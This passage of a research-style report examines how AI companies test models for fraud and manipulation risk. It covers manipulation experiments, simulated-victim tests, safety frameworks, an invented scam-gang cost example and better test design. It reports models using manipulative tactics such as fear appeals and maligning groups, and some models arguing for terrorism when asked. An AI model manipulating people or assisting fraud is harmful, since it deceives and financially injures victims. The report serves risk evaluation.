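| Held their original view more strongly | Yes, especially with instructions to manipulate | Yes | No, and less than with the cards when the model had no such instructions |
| Changed sides | Yes | Yes | Only with instructions to manipulate |
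| Asked for advice or signed a petition | No | Yes | No |
| Committed money | Yes | No | No |

Success on one topic did not predict success on another. Results from India also differed from British or American results in 22 of 24 comparisons. A test of British adults discussing public policy is therefore weak evidence about an investment scam aimed at people in India.

Akbulut and colleagues separate propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, from efficacy, which is how often people change their views or behaviour. To measure propensity, they had another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear and false promises. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of Gemini's replies when it was told to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent when it was not. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's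 views on policy or got them to sign the petition.

Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired, since people changed their beliefs less often in conversations that included them. People changed their beliefs more often when the model maligned other groups. These correlations may not be causal, because the model might have appealed to fear when somebody resisted. No tactic was significantly associated with what people did afterwards, so counting manipulative replies is a poor substitute for measuring behaviour.

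The comparison with static cards also makes efficacy hard to interpret. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that discussing the funds may have engaged people more deeply with the technical details than reading the cards did, which would not be manipulation. In the health experiments, the cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they contained supposed focus-group reviews, which would have made the model look weaker by comparison.

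### Simulated targets and tests of willingness

Some tests replace the human target with another model. CyberSecEval 3, a set of security tests that Meta published in 2024, had a model hold a spear-phishing conversation with a second model playing the victim. Meta concluded that its largest Llama 3 model could automate moderately persuasive attacks. Squire's 2026 experiment with fake furniture sales was similar, but counted payments.

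Testing with simulated victims costs little and hurts nobody, but they don't necessarily behave like people. When Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared more often than in the real ones. Simulations may be useful for finding models that need closer testing, but they cannot show what share of people would pay a scammer.

Other tests measure only whether a model attempts persuasion. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to argue for terrorism and other plainly harmful acts. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did so in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. Gemini 3 Pro did so in about 90 per cent at its low reasoning setting and 25 per cent at its high one.

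Such a test is less useful for fraud, because a scammer's requests can look innocent. A model has little reason to refuse to write a friendly reply to a new acquaintance or a polite reminder about an invoice. For the same reason, the filters tested by Gressel and colleagues missed most romance-baiting dialogues.

The next table compares these tests and two experiments from earlier sections with the harm equation, H = N × d × r × s × L.

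| Test | Closest factor | Factors fixed or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation experiments (Akbulut and colleagues) | s, with real people and very small sums | N, d, r and L |
| CyberSecEval 3 (Meta) | s, with a model as the victim | N, d, r and L |
| Willingness to persuade (Kowal and colleagues) | None | All five |
| Phishing emails at a university (Czybik and colleagues) | r | N, s and L, and mostly d because the emails bypassed the spam filter |
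| Week-long chats (Gressel and colleagues) | s, with installing an app in place of paying | N, d, r and L |

None of them measures L, the loss per victim, which varies enormously between types of fraud. Cost limits how many messages an offender can send and how many conversations they can hold, although it is not a separate factor in the equation.

### Fraud in the companies' safety frameworks

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that list the capabilities they consider most dangerous and what they will do if a model has them. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a risk must be:

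- plausible
- measurable
- severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
- net new, meaning impossible at that scale or cost, or for that kind of attacker, with the tools of about 2021
- immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks did not fit these criteria and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It referred specifically to the definition of severe harm but did not explain which criteria persuasion failed. In the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These measures were mainly about politics, so they did not settle how OpenAI would assess a model's usefulness for fraud. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics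 objected to the removal of persuasion.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with Californian and European rules, has since listed harmful manipulation again, as a systemic risk. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI has set three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. The framework mentions theft and extortion only under loss of control, as things a model might do on its own. Fraud committed by a criminal using the model would not clearly fall into any category unless it involved a cyberattack.

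In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise its *Preparedness Framework*. The announcement covers security, monitoring and alignment but does not mention fraud or persuasion.

Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the other direction, adding harmful manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and this could reasonably cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls this level exploratory.

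The definition applies to changes that happen "over the course of interactions with the model". That could include a romance scam in which software chats with the victim, but not a phishing email whose recipient never interacts with the model. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues have the same limit, because they did not assess models as tools for writing deceptive content. Google's separate level for cyberattacks might cover phishing, but only as part of a high-impact attack.

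Google continues to test for manipulation. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 14 pages to it, including a section on independent external testing. The report's chapter on safeguards against misuse has headings for cyberattacks and weapons but not for manipulation.

Anthropic set no threshold for persuasion in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, because it considered the capability too poorly understood for a formal commitment. It has dealt with fraud mainly by looking for misuse, as in the cases described in the previous section.

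### Is fraud severe enough to track?

Fraud does enough damage to justify measuring what AI adds to it. Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses from online crime in 2025, and the Consumer Federation of America estimates the true figure at $148.2 billion. Victims who send their savings in cryptocurrency rarely get them back. Large-scale fraud is not new, but OpenAI's "net new" criterion also covers harm that used to cost more to cause, so software that replaced the forced labourers in a scam compound might qualify.

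The argument against tracking fraud is that OpenAI sets its bar much higher than this. Even on the federation's estimate, AI would have to more than double current American losses from online crime to cause $200 billion of damage in one year. Fraud also builds up gradually, which gives banks and the public time to respond. Google gives similar reasons for not recommending very costly security for models that reach its manipulation level, citing the lower "velocity" of the harm and possible social defences.

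Whether a model exceeds a company's risk threshold can depend on how the company adds up the losses. If a model raised American losses by 20 per cent on the federation's estimate, the added losses would be about $30 billion a year and would pass $200 billion in under seven years. OpenAI also counts a risk as systemic if a model could contribute to more than $1 billion of losses from a single incident. The scams that Chainalysis linked to AI vendors took in $3.2 million each on average, so it would take more than 300 of them to reach $1 billion. If each scam counts as a separate incident, a model could fall below this threshold even if total losses were far above $1 billion.

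Treating fraud like a biological weapon would be excessive, but companies can still include it in their evaluations. Google already has a lower category, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. It uses these levels for some weapons and loss-of-control risks and has said it may add others. Fraud would fit there, with regular tests and safeguards in proportion to the harm.

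### How a click test can choose the wrong model

An invented example shows why the choice of test matters. A gang runs both the phishing campaign and the investment scam from the earlier examples at once. Without AI, its emails have a click rate of 2 per cent and cause $20,000 of losses. Its texts bring in 200 promising replies, but the staff have time for only 50 month-long conversations, and one in ten of those ends in a loss of $118,500.

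The gang can use one of two new models. The "click model" doubles the response to emails and texts but cannot hold a long conversation. The "conversation model" doesn't improve the opening messages, but it makes month-long conversations so cheap that the gang can pursue all 200 promising replies. It succeeds half as often as the staff, so one conversation in 20 ends in a loss for the victim.

| | No new model | Click model | Conversation model |
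|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Losses from phishing | $20,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Promising replies to the texts | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Conversations held | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Victims of the investment scam | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Losses from the investment scam | $592,500 | $592,500 | $1,185,000 |
| Total losses | $612,500 | $632,500 | $1,205,000 |

The conversation model adds $592,500 of losses, almost 30 times the $20,000 that the click model adds. It would still add more than the click model if it succeeded in only 3 per cent of its conversations. But a click test ranks the click model as more dangerous and shows no problem with the conversation model.

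The ranking depends on the offender. The conversation model would not help a gang that only sent phishing emails, or an investment fraud gang that received fewer promising replies than its staff could handle. Evaluators therefore need to specify what kind of fraud a test represents and what currently limits that fraud.

Testing each capability separately can also understate the danger. If the gang had both models, it would get 400 promising replies and could pursue all of them. At one success in 20, the investment scam would have 20 victims, and total losses would be $2.41 million, an increase of about $1.8 million. That is nearly three times the sum of the separate increases. A single new model could easily have both abilities.

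### Designing a better test

A fair test needs a matched comparison. In Braunschweig, matching cut the apparent advantage of AI tailoring from almost threefold to 1.8-fold. The generic message should also be the best available, because a good lure can raise clicks as much as careful tailoring. Testers could have several people and models write generic messages, choose the best in a small trial, and compare it with the tailored ones on new participants.

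The right baseline depends on what the test is for. Google measures additional harm against a world without generative AI, which shows how much harm the technology as a whole adds. To decide whether to release a particular model, a company also needs to know how much harm it would add beyond what offenders can already do with existing models. A model could be very useful to scammers but add almost no harm because an equally good one is already available.

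Phishing tests should measure whether people enter data as well as whether they click, because the lures that Bethany and colleagues compared differed more in data entry than in clicks. Tests should also measure actions as well as beliefs, since Gemini changed people's views on policy without making them significantly more likely to donate. For long scams, tests should measure payments, or a close substitute, after weeks of contact rather than opinions after five exchanges.

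Results should include the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including any human supervision, divided by the number that succeed. Suppose one model succeeds in 10 per cent of conversations at $5 each, and another succeeds in 2 per cent at 10 cents each. A success costs $50 with the first model and $5 with the second, although a test of persuasiveness alone would favour the first.

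Realistic outcomes need large samples because they are rare. For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation for the number of people needed in each is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates. This gives an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference at the 5 per cent significance level. To detect the matched difference in Braunschweig, between click rates of 5.9 and 10.4 per cent, a test needs about 580 people per group. If the outcome were payment and tailoring raised it from 0.5 to 1 per cent (invented figures), it would need about 4,700.

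A small test can be falsely reassuring. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more than earlier models, but said it had seen no evidence that the model was more effective. Kowal and colleagues point out that the estimated odds of people changing sides had more than doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with very wide error bars. They conclude that Gemini 3 Pro was probably more persuasive. The data were too imprecise to establish that or rule it out.

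A safety test should therefore report the largest increase that fits the data, as well as whether the difference is significant. OpenAI has sometimes applied a similar rule to other risks, treating a model as dangerous because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold. Applying this rule to manipulation would give companies a reason to run larger tests.

Companies also need to repeat the tests, because even an update to a model can change how persuasive it is, as happened with GPT-4o. Kowal and colleagues found that attempts at harmful persuasion rose and fell between releases of Gemini Pro with no clear trend. Further training by users can matter too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Fortune, criticised the company's 2025 framework for no longer requiring safety tests of models that have had such training.

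A fall in price should trigger a new test even if the model itself hasn't changed, because it makes poorer targets worth pursuing.

### Measuring reach through monitoring

No laboratory test can measure N, because reach depends mostly on things outside the model, such as Storm's infected computers, the road-toll gang's replaceable websites, accounts to send from and a way to collect the money. Two gangs using the same model could therefore cause very different amounts of harm, even though the model would get the same test score in both cases.

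Developers can learn more about reach after release by monitoring how people use their models. They can look for one customer who writes to thousands of people, or many accounts that run the same romance scam under different names. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists such monitoring as a possible safeguard against malicious users, meant to stop them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
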